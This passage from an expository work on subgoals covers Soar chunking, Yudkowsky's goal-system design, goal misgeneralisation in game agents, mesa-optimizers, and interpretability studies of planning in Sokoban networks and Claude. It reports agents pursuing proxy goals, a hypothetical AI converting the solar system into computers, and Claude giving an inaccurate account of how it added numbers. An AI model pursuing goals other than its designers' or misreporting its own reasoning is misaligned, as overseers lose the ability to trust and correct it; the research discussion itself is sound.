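Older versions of Soar recorded only which facts each rule had matched. The current version also records why they matched, including which values could vary and within what limits. The Soar manual compares the two methods on an agent that does subtraction. One of the old chunks covers taking 7 from 0 when the next column has a 0 on top and the one after that has a 5, as in 500 − 7. The corresponding new chunk covers any column that has to borrow across a zero. The agent learned 1,263 chunks with the old method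 and eight with the new one.

The opposite fault, a rule that is too broad, arises when a result depends partly on the order in which the agent tried things. Suppose an agent that repairs toasters has been programmed to conclude that the heating element is broken only as a last resort, after it has checked the plug and the fuse. If Soar leaves the programmer's preference out of the record, the chunk may be a rule for concluding that any dead toaster has a broken element, whether or not the plug has been checked. The chunk then lacks information that the agent relied on, which was in the flow of control, in Cummins's sense.

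Soar's designers used to assume that preferences between operators would speed up a search without affecting whether its result was correct. According to the manual, this is not true for every agent. The current version of Soar can therefore trace a result back through the preferences needed to choose each operator. This adds the missing conditions to the chunk and makes it more specific.

A chunk may also be wrong because the agent guessed. *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes chunks as summaries of problem-solving, and *Flexibly Instructable Agents* points out that this problem-solving can include inductive steps, which go beyond what the evidence guarantees. If an agent concludes from a few dead appliances that the plug is always the problem, chunking turns that guess into a rule. A complete record of the reasoning would show where the agent guessed, but the rule could still be wrong.

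Finally, a correct rule can take too long to match. Laird and colleagues considered a chunk with seven similar conditions, each of which could match any of seven facts about the board. Soar would have generated all 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to pair the conditions with the facts. They solved this by merging the seven conditions into one and moving it to a separate rule. Putting a chunk's conditions in a better order sometimes made the program more than ten times faster. The current version of Soar leaves chunking off by default.

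### Subgoals as beliefs

Yudkowsky designed his goal system for an AI that could rewrite its own code. The AI's only final goal would be what he called Friendliness, roughly benevolence towards people. Its other goals, including self-improvement, would be subgoals. He called a goal system "cleanly causal" if one can regard it as containing only final goals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal in such a system is just a belief that one event leads to another, and the subgoal is desirable to the extent that it leads to a final goal.

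Something that doesn't lead to Friendliness is therefore not desirable at all, so Friendliness doesn't have to outweigh it. This holds even if each step that seems to connect it to Friendliness looks sound separately. For example, the night bus may usually get people to the airport, and being at the airport may usually get people onto a flight, but if the bus always arrives after the last flight has left, someone who wants to fly tonight has no reason to take it. Yudkowsky required the agent to notice such exceptions rather than simply pass desirability back from one link to the next.

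He also warned programmers never to turn one of their own subgoals into a final goal for the AI. In his example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI kills everybody by converting the solar system into computers to work on it. This plan defeats its own purpose if the AI pursues the proof only because somebody asked for it, but if programmers have made the proof a final goal, the goal system contains no reason to reject the plan. The agent with the flat bonus for reaching a checkpoint had the same fault on a smaller scale.

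A young AI may not be able to see why a subgoal is useful, so Yudkowsky's design lets programmers tell it. The AI treats what they say as evidence. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent probability to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It also assigns a 90 per cent probability to the programmers making this claim if it is true, and 0.01 per cent if it is false. In 100,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 10,000, and the programmers would make it in 9,000 of those. It would be false in the other 90,000, and they would make it in nine. Once they have made the claim, the AI's confidence in it rises to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9 per cent. Experience can later confirm the claim, and the AI then no longer has to rely on the programmers' word.

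### Flashing a monitor to make thunder

Yudkowsky showed how such a system would give up a subgoal with the example of an AI that wants a loud noise, worth 100 to it. It has a microphone, a camera and a monitor that it can flash. During a thunderstorm it observes that a loud noise usually follows a bright flash. It becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes cause noise, and expects a noise after 95 per cent of flashes if they do. The expected payoff of flashing the monitor is therefore

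0.80 × 0.95 × 100 = 76

A flash costs 1, so the AI tries one, but there is no noise. Out of 100 possible cases, the hypothesis would be right with a noise in 76, right without a noise in four, and wrong in 20. The silence rules out the first 76. Confidence in the hypothesis falls to 4/24, or about 17 per cent, and the expected payoff of another flash falls to about 16. This is still more than a flash costs, so the AI tries again. After a second silence, its confidence is only 1 per cent and another flash is worth about 0.94, so the AI stops because a flash would cost more than it is worth.

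(Yudkowsky also allowed for a small chance that real lightning would strike at the same moment. This changes the figures slightly but not the decision.)

The AI stops without punishment because its subgoal was only a belief, which the evidence no longer supports. It gives up sooner than the rat with a stored value because its prediction was so definite. If it had expected a noise after only half of all flashes, it would have tried eight flashes before giving up. It also has only two hypotheses, whereas an AI that considered whether its monitor was too dim might have looked for a brighter one.

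Yudkowsky contrasted this with an associative goal system, in which things become desirable by being similar to or connected with something desirable, whether or not they cause it. During the storm, such a system would come to value flashes themselves. It would then keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed.

### Curiosity that survives failure

An AI that abandons a subgoal after two failures might seem unable to be curious, since most exploration finds nothing. People have a drive to explore that doesn't depend on results. Yudkowsky argued that a belief can be just as persistent if it includes the fact that curiosity rarely pays off. In his example, programmers tell the AI with 98 per cent confidence that about one attempt in a thousand leads to a very valuable discovery. A failure is then almost as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it provides very little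 evidence against the claim. If every attempt fails, the AI's confidence falls as follows:

| Failed attempts | Confidence that curiosity pays off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98 per cent |
| 416 | 97 per cent |
| 947 | 95 per cent |
| 1,694 | 90 per cent |
| 6,086 | 10 per cent |
| 8,483 | 1 per cent |

How long the AI should continue depends on what a discovery is worth. If a discovery is worth the effort of 10,000 attempts, the AI should keep trying as long as its confidence stays above 10 per cent, so it would give up after about 6,086 failures. If curiosity does pay off once in a thousand attempts, the chance of that many failures in a row is only about 0.2 per cent.

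For thousands of attempts, an observer would find it hard to tell this AI from one that explored for its own sake. Changing the AI's beliefs would be a quicker test than waiting. If a source it trusted told it that nothing remained to be discovered, an AI with the subgoal should stop exploring, while one with an independent drive might continue.

The method depends on the success rate the programmers state. If they exaggerate and claim that one attempt in ten succeeds, the AI's confidence will fall below 10 per cent after 58 failures. If the true rate is one in a thousand, there is a 94 per cent chance that the first 58 attempts will all fail, so the exaggeration would probably destroy the curiosity it was meant to encourage. Yudkowsky insisted on honest statements because he thought an AI that caught its programmers exaggerating would begin to discount everything else they told it.

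As a weaker fallback, he also allowed programmers to state that a behaviour eventually serves the final goal when they can't explain how. An inspector could then find the subgoal and see which final goal it was supposed to serve, but the only reason on record would be the programmers' assertion. The AI would be like the expert who has memorized "check the plug" from a manual, except that it would have a record that the rule rests on somebody else's judgment and could revise the rule if that judgment proved wrong.

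### Habits and where they come from

A system of beliefs can still acquire habits. An AI that often pursues a subgoal tends to collect shortcuts for it, and these may keep operating when the subgoal no longer makes sense. Yudkowsky called this habituation, and deliberately illustrated it with an example that no person would imitate. For eight weeks, a programmer asks the AI the time between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. When the programmer then asks at 7:13, the AI answers "Six-thirteen PM", because it read the minutes from the clock but supplied the hour from habit.

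Yudkowsky considered most such errors harmless and thought they would become rarer as the AI became more intelligent. The AI would try to avoid them, since a habit that ignores circumstances is a poor way to achieve its goals. He made an exception for habits in decisions that change the goal system, because a mistake there could change the AI's goals and so remove its reason to correct the mistake. He wanted the AI to make all such decisions with full deliberation.

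His main remedy was to record where each shortcut came from, so that when the AI gives up a subgoal, it can find and withdraw the shortcuts that depended on that subgoal. A chunk in Soar keeps the facts that the reasoning used, but its conditions need not include the beliefs that connected those facts to the goal, so the two designs would respond differently to some changes.

| What changes | A chunk in Soar | A shortcut linked to its subgoal |
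|---|---|---|
| The goal | Stops firing if its conditions mention the goal | The AI withdraws it with the subgoal |
| A fact that the reasoning used | Stops firing | The AI withdraws it if the subgoal no longer makes sense |
| A belief about what leads to what proves false | May keep firing | The AI withdraws it with the subgoal |
| Something that nobody had considered | Keeps firing | Keeps operating until the AI notices the connection |

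The system also has to update every shortcut in time once the goal it serves has been achieved. Yudkowsky considered an AI that had achieved its goal in a way that no later event could undo. All further actions would be equally worthless to it, so it might stop. But if it had not updated all its subgoals, it might still treat some as valid and could go on pursuing them with nothing further to gain.

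Yudkowsky also expected an AI to restore any feature it had good reason to have. If somebody deleted its fast sorting method, it would notice the gap and write another. An inspector could therefore test whether a rule serves a goal the agent still has by deleting the rule and seeing whether the agent makes a new one. A Soar agent with chunking switched on should pass, because without the chunk it would meet the old impasse, work through the subgoal again, and learn a similar chunk. The chess program with a plain instruction to bring its queen out would fail, because nothing else in it would lead it to write the instruction again.

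### The cost of checking

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep records and to recheck the whole path from subgoal to final goal before any major action. He thought this would take very little time on fast computers, and claimed a well-designed system of his kind would never be more than 1 per cent slower than an associative one. He offered this as a challenge to critics and gave no proof or measurements.

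The bookkeeping could take little computation if the AI evaluates each link between goals once and reuses the results. Suppose an AI has ten layers of three subgoals each. Every subgoal serves all three in the layer above, and those in the top layer serve the final goal. A subgoal in the bottom layer has 3⁹ = 19,683 paths to the final goal, but the whole network has only 84 links.

But this shortcut assumes that a path is sound whenever each of its links is, and the night bus is a counterexample. To catch such cases, the AI would have to examine combinations of links, of which there may be thousands. It would also have to check whether each link still holds, which may require predicting events in the world. The AI can look up its belief that buses go to the airport almost instantly, but checking tonight's timetable takes longer.

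Yudkowsky proposed that an AI save effort by using quick rules to invent plans and running the full check only on the plan it chooses. If a quick check takes a thousandth of a second and a full one takes a second, the AI can compare 1,000 plans and check the winner in two seconds. Checking them all in full would take nearly 17 minutes. He acknowledged that thinking about a danger after making a plan only partly makes up for having ignored it while making the plan. The final check can reject a bad plan, but the quick rules may never have produced a better one.

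The AI must also recognize which actions are major. People know without much thought that dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window needs more care than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could roughly judge an action's importance by how much matter or computer memory it affects. But a million small decisions, each altering 64 kilobytes of memory, could together damage 64 gigabytes without any one seeming important enough to check. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI capable of serious harm would make this mistake, but he suggested safeguards, such as random sampling to detect many small decisions that have the same effect.

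He did not make the design depend on the claim about speed. If full checking took too much computation, the AI could use approximations, as long as it treated an outdated subgoal as an error to correct rather than something it wanted. This position is more plausible than the 1 per cent figure, and it resembles Railton's condition for people who act from habit.

Soar provides some evidence about the resources needed to record what each rule is for, although nobody has compared it with an associative system in a way that would test Yudkowsky's claim. Its chunks have sometimes taken a lot of computation to match, but the fuller record also left the subtraction agent with far fewer rules to store and match.

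## Whether game-playing neural networks represent subgoals

People can read Soar's rules because its designers chose a format for them. A neural network that learns a game from rewards instead stores everything it learns in the strengths of its connections, none of which is labeled as a rule or a goal. People therefore tend to infer the network's goal from how it plays, and a wrong inference can go unnoticed until the game changes.

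### An agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 different levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still coped with the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

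They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new circumstances but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, unlike the bonus for reaching a checkpoint. But going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour one over the other.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The researchers thought the agent did slightly better only because it avoided monsters and was less likely to get stuck. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and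 colleagues were promoting their own remedy, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also reproduced the failure. It disappeared when Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of the level.

"Go right" describes the agent's behaviour well, but the agent could be following a bare rule or pursuing a goal. It might simply move right whenever nothing is in the way, or it might have an internal state that represents the right-hand end of the level and choose moves because they lead there. Both would produce the same behaviour in levels that run from left to right.

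In another of Langosco's experiments, a simple rule is a less plausible explanation of the agent's behavior. The agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Reaching a corner of a maze usually requires moving away from it for a while, so a rule of moving up and to the right would not have been enough. But the agent might have relied on learned cues about which passages are dead ends, without representing the corner as a destination.

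A third game involved an actual subgoal. The agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were now useless.

The agent in CoinRun had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Someone who saw only those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

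Langosco and colleagues also tried to define goal-directed behaviour from an agent's path alone. Their method compares explanations in which the agent has a destination with explanations in which it is a set of reflexes. They tested it on artificial paths across a grid, with reflexes that responded only to the square directly ahead. For paths that led reliably to a goal's former location, the probability that the agent had a destination was 0.9999. For paths that followed a memorized route and then wandered at random, it was 0.07. The method is much like Dennett's intentional stance with probabilities added. It can identify the destination that best predicts a path, but not what in the agent produces the path.

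### Search and collections of heuristics

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between systems that have been optimized and systems that optimize. People designed the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. A neural network may likewise be a collection of heuristics that training has shaped to produce good results. Or it may run its own search, comparing possible actions by how well they meet some objective. Hubinger and colleagues called this second kind of network a mesa-optimizer, and asked what its objective would be and whether it would match the one used in training.

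Good performance does not show whether a network represents subgoals or relies on heuristics, even on tasks that seem to require a general method. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues in which networks did arithmetic by combining many heuristics instead of following a general procedure. Langosco and colleagues said their experiments did not demonstrate mesa-optimization, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search. A system can also combine search with heuristics, as Deep Blue did.

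### Reading and changing a network's activity

To find out what a network contains, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a particular quantity from the network's internal activity. The activity at one place in the network is a list of numbers, **g**. For each possible answer *k*, a linear probe has a list of weights, **w**ₖ. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

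score(*k*) = **w**ₖ · **g**

The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. For example, suppose the activity is (2, 1), the weights for "left" are (1, 0) and the weights for "right" are (0, 1.5). The scores are 2 for "left" and 1.5 for "right", so the probe's reading is "left".

A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily extracted form. To make sure the probe isn't computing the answer itself, researchers keep it simple and compare it with a probe given only the network's input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tries to decode a language model's next ten moves on a grid, also uses a decoder designed to do as little planning as possible.

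But the network may not use the information. A speedometer shows how fast a car is going, yet pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the network's activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. One method is to take a probe's weights for an answer and add them to the activity. In the example, adding the weights for "right" gives (2, 2.5), and the scores become 2 for "left" and 3.75 for "right".

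Adding **w**ₖ always raises the score for *k* by the sum of the squared weights in **w**ₖ, so the score for "right" had to rise. The probe's new reading is therefore no evidence about the network. Evidence can come instead from a change in the network's moves, provided that adding a random vector of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The most thorough studies of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The studies examine a network called DRC, whose design Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It learns only from rewards and has no built-in component for predicting the results of actions. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board,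 with 32 numbers for every square.

Guez and colleagues found that the network solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move. That suggests planning, but a network using complicated heuristics might also benefit from extra time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network itself. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

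Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never. The correct ones depended on what the network did in the rest of the level. A probe could often be right by always predicting "never", so the researchers used a score that gave all five classes equal weight.

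Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes given only the board. A probe that read the memory at a single square did almost as well as one that also read the surrounding squares, so the network stores most of this information at the square it concerns. The memory probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows.

The routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, it first had a short route for a box through a corridor, but pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Within a few passes through the layers, a longer route had replaced it. In other levels, the routes for two boxes first led to the same target, and then one switched to a different target. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a route in the middle of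 a level, the network found another way in all five of their published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five, so, like Pettit's alarms, it responded more reliably to a blocked route than to a needlessly long one.

These are selected examples from levels that Bush and colleagues designed, but the researchers also measured the effect of extra time. Making the player stand still for five steps gave the network 15 more passes through its layers, during which the plan became a better prediction of what the network later did. In another set of levels, the player had to avoid blocking a corridor with a box at its far end. The network solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor immediately, but needed three steps of standing still to solve half of those with a 14-square corridor. One would expect this if a search had to work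 back along the corridor.

For the main intervention, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes for the probe's weights and for random weights of similar size.

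| Layer changed | Player's route, probe's weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random weights worked surprisingly often for the player's route, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can drive the player off it, but their success varied a lot from one set to another. The probe's weights did much better, and after the intervention the rest of the plan usually changed to fit the new route. The network therefore uses these representations to choose its moves.

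### How the network builds a route

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a similar network had a plan, which predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The paper also reported that the network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Every step incurs a small penalty, so pacing is worthwhile only as a means to a better plan. This makes pacing a subgoal in the normative sense, although the network may not represent what it gains by pacing.

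In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of how the network plans. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. They examined all of them and found 59 whose activity at a square indicates a future move there, usually in one particular direction. Some of these cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that will happen on the same square at different times.

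When the researchers erased what these 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5 per cent. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

A route begins as activity next to a box and next to a target. Connections between neighbouring squares then extend it one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. These connections are stronger for continuing straight than for turning. Walls produce negative activity. When a route reaches a dead end, this negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it, so another can develop. When two directions compete at the same square, they suppress each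 other until only the stronger is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by altering the network's activity and connections. When they made the negative activity at a wall positive, the network did not abandon the dead end and planned a route through the wall. When they removed the connections that let two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the connections that extend routes, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

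The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, which is the better choice because each step carries a penalty of 0.1. But the researchers found no record of a route's length in the path channels. The network normally picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

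The preference for short routes is therefore inexplicit information in Cummins's sense. It lies in the flow of control, like the order of examining moves that led the chess program to its queen. The heuristic is well justified, since the route completed first is nearly always the shorter one. A network can evidently search for a plan and still use a heuristic it doesn't represent to choose between the plans it finds.

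Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer. That is reasonable if the term requires only an internal search that favours some outcomes over others. They found the same main parts in four other networks they had trained separately. But they could not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player one square sometimes changes its plan.

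It is less clear that the network represents an objective. It represents where the targets are and how to get boxes to them. The rule that boxes should go to targets seems to lie in the connections, which start a route at every target, so the network follows this rule without representing it. Bush and colleagues found that it even planned routes on boards with no player to push the boxes. The critic's estimate of future reward doesn't appear to direct the planning either. Taufeeque and colleagues thought the estimate probably came from counting the active squares in the plan.

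### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban suits this kind of study because boxes and targets are obvious places to start looking. Chess is a harder case. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves, without the search. They concluded that it had learned to look ahead by itself, but claimed this only for certain positions.

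*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seemed to consider more than one line of play. How far it looked ahead depended strongly on the position, whereas the Sokoban network applies the same route-building connections to every square of every board.

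*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that learned priors, general expectations formed in training about which moves are likely to be good, can override Leela's look-ahead. If so, a network may work out a good continuation and then play a different move out of something like habit, as the professor did when he walked to a door he knew was closed. Researchers who find look-ahead in a network therefore still need to show that it determined a particular move before using it to explain that move.

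### From a future move to a subgoal

A probe can decode a network's plan correctly but still partly misidentify where the network stores it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with future moves. When they used such a probe to change the player's next move, they succeeded in 20.7 per cent of cases, compared with 53.2 per cent when they changed the channels they had identified for the player's movements. For box movements, the success rates were much closer, at 82.5 per cent with the probe and 86.3 per cent with the channels.

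A more basic objection is that a network could represent a future move without having it as a subgoal. The representation might be only a forecast that doesn't influence what the network does. Bush's interventions rule this out for the Sokoban network, because changing its represented plan changed the moves it made.

The move might also be a stored instruction that applies only when a certain point is reached, like "turn left at the church" in a list of directions. Such an instruction affects what the traveller does at the church but not before. A subgoal should also affect earlier choices, because the agent has to bring it about.

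Bush and colleagues also tested the network on 200 levels in which a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. The network solved none of these levels without extra time. When the researchers added the probe's weights for the player stepping onto the entrance, the network solved levels that it otherwise failed. To do so, it had to push the nearer box out of the way before stepping onto the entrance, so representing the later step had changed an earlier one.

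That is how a subgoal should work, but there is a simpler explanation. The added step conflicts with pushing a box onto the same square, so it may just have suppressed the bad push and given the search enough time to finish. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a later step that the player can reach only after some unusual preparation, then checking whether the preparation appears in the plan.

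A subgoal should also disappear when it no longer leads to a further goal. The network's planned pushes toward a target disappear when a wall blocks the route, and Taufeeque's account explains how. A devaluation test would go further by making the target worthless, but this network cannot learn during play that a target has lost its value. The evidence so far concerns only the link between a step and the target.

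| What researchers need to show | What it rules out | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| A simple probe reads the state better from the network than from its input | The probe works out the answer itself | Yes |
| Changing the state changes the play more than a random change does | The network carries the information but doesn't use it | Yes |
| Adding the state changes earlier actions in order to reach it | The state is a stored instruction | Probably, in the corridor levels |
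| The state disappears when it no longer leads to the goal | The state is a final goal or a fixed habit | Yes, when a wall blocks the route |

By this standard, the planned positions of boxes on the way to a target are probably represented subgoals. The coin experiments don't show whether the CoinRun agent represents the end of the level in the same way, because Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's moves and its critic's estimates but did not look for a plan inside it.

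The standard is also hard to apply to less familiar tasks, because researchers must decide in advance which states to look for. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists criteria for emergent planning that closely resemble Bush's findings. For example, a probe should predict several steps ahead, and the plan should improve over successive passes and change when a route is impossible. But the list also mentions boxes, targets and the particular kind of memory that DRC uses. In a task without such obvious features, a probe might fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong states.

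## Plans inside language models and plans they write down

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming couplets give researchers an obvious state to look for inside the model, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. The model could write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it, which would make the rhyme word a subgoal. Unlike the Sokoban network, language models can also write down reasons for what they do.

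### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations. This network uses 30 million "features", many of which are active only for a recognizable concept, such as a particular word. They traced how the features affect one another in the second network, then checked the result by changing Claude's own internal activity.

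Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote words that led up to "habit" instead.

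They then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the next line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it normally wrote about a peaceful night, but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, changing the planned word at other points in the text had no effect.

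A subgoal should affect the steps that lead to it, and the planned rhyme word does. This is clearer evidence than the corridor levels gave for the Sokoban network, because the changed lines make sense only as preparation for the new ending. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the features in the other poems or Claude doesn't always plan. They said that their published examples were successes and that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

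Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found the same kind of planning in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by a different method. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model represented "fight" internally before writing "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

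### Rhymes without preparation

Smaller models seem to represent the rhyme a line needs without choosing earlier words to lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is not backward planning.

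Researchers tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

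When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the planned word in cases where a model had succeeded, the model became less likely to write "an". When they made those features five times as active in cases where it had failed, "an" became more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The effect was much weaker when they kept the network's other features from responding. The representation of "accountant" therefore works largely by activating other features that favour "an", not just because the two words tend to occur together.

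Couplets were harder. Given 985 first lines, the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers could follow the process in the larger models, which detect when the second line is about to finish and retrieve the sound they have to match from the end of the first line. When the researchers changed the represented sound at the end of the first line, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time.

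To find out whether these models also prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and the one the model wrote after the change. They then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the words it had written after the change did not make the new rhyme more likely.

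The rhyme sound in these models is more like a rule triggered by a cue, such as "turn left at the church", than like a subgoal. The models did show some signs of planning over shorter distances. For example, features for "night" could lead a model to write the whole phrase "in the night", and larger models adapted the preceding words more often. But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

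Other studies also find differences by model size, though not all of them test for preparation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme word from a model's activity at the line break and at the start of the next line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the largest gain in accuracy from probing at the line break instead of the next line's start grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. This shows that the larger models hold more information about the rhyme at the line break, but not that they use it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, did change models' activity and could alter the rhyme in many of them. They found signs of planning even in the smallest models they tested, though weaker than in larger ones.

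Hanna and Ameisen suggested that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways of predicting text. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the words before it. When the text is a poem, the human poet has already set up the rhymes, so the model can predict them without preparing for them itself. Reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because the model then has to continue from its own words. This could help explain why Claude prepares for rhymes better than the Qwen models do, but the studies also used different methods, and Lindsey and colleagues selected their examples.

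### Adding 36 and 59

Language models also solve some problems by combining heuristics, with no sign of a subgoal. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the sum and works out the last digit at the same time. One set of features responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and indicates a total near 92. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicates a total ending in 5. The correct answer, 95, is the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

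*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) studies networks that do arithmetic with many heuristics, and sorts individual neurons by the rule each one seems to follow. Some respond when the result lies in a certain range, for example, and others when its digits fit a certain pattern. Each rule is useful only because it contributes to a correct sum, but this account doesn't require the model to represent that contribution.

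The rules can be very general. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for adding 6 and 9 were also active when Claude read a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and Claude predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, it predicted 1998.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. They explained that the model learns to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, but learns to add through whatever changes to its connections make its answers more accurate. One example can't show how often explanations go wrong in this way. But like the fielder's claim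 that he senses where the ball will fall, Claude's explanation is plausible and provides little evidence of how the skill works.

Longer calculations involve a sequence of intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and asked for only the answer. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order at successively deeper layers of the network, and further experiments confirmed that the model used them at those layers. So a model may work through a calculation in steps and use heuristics for each one.

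### What a model is ready to say

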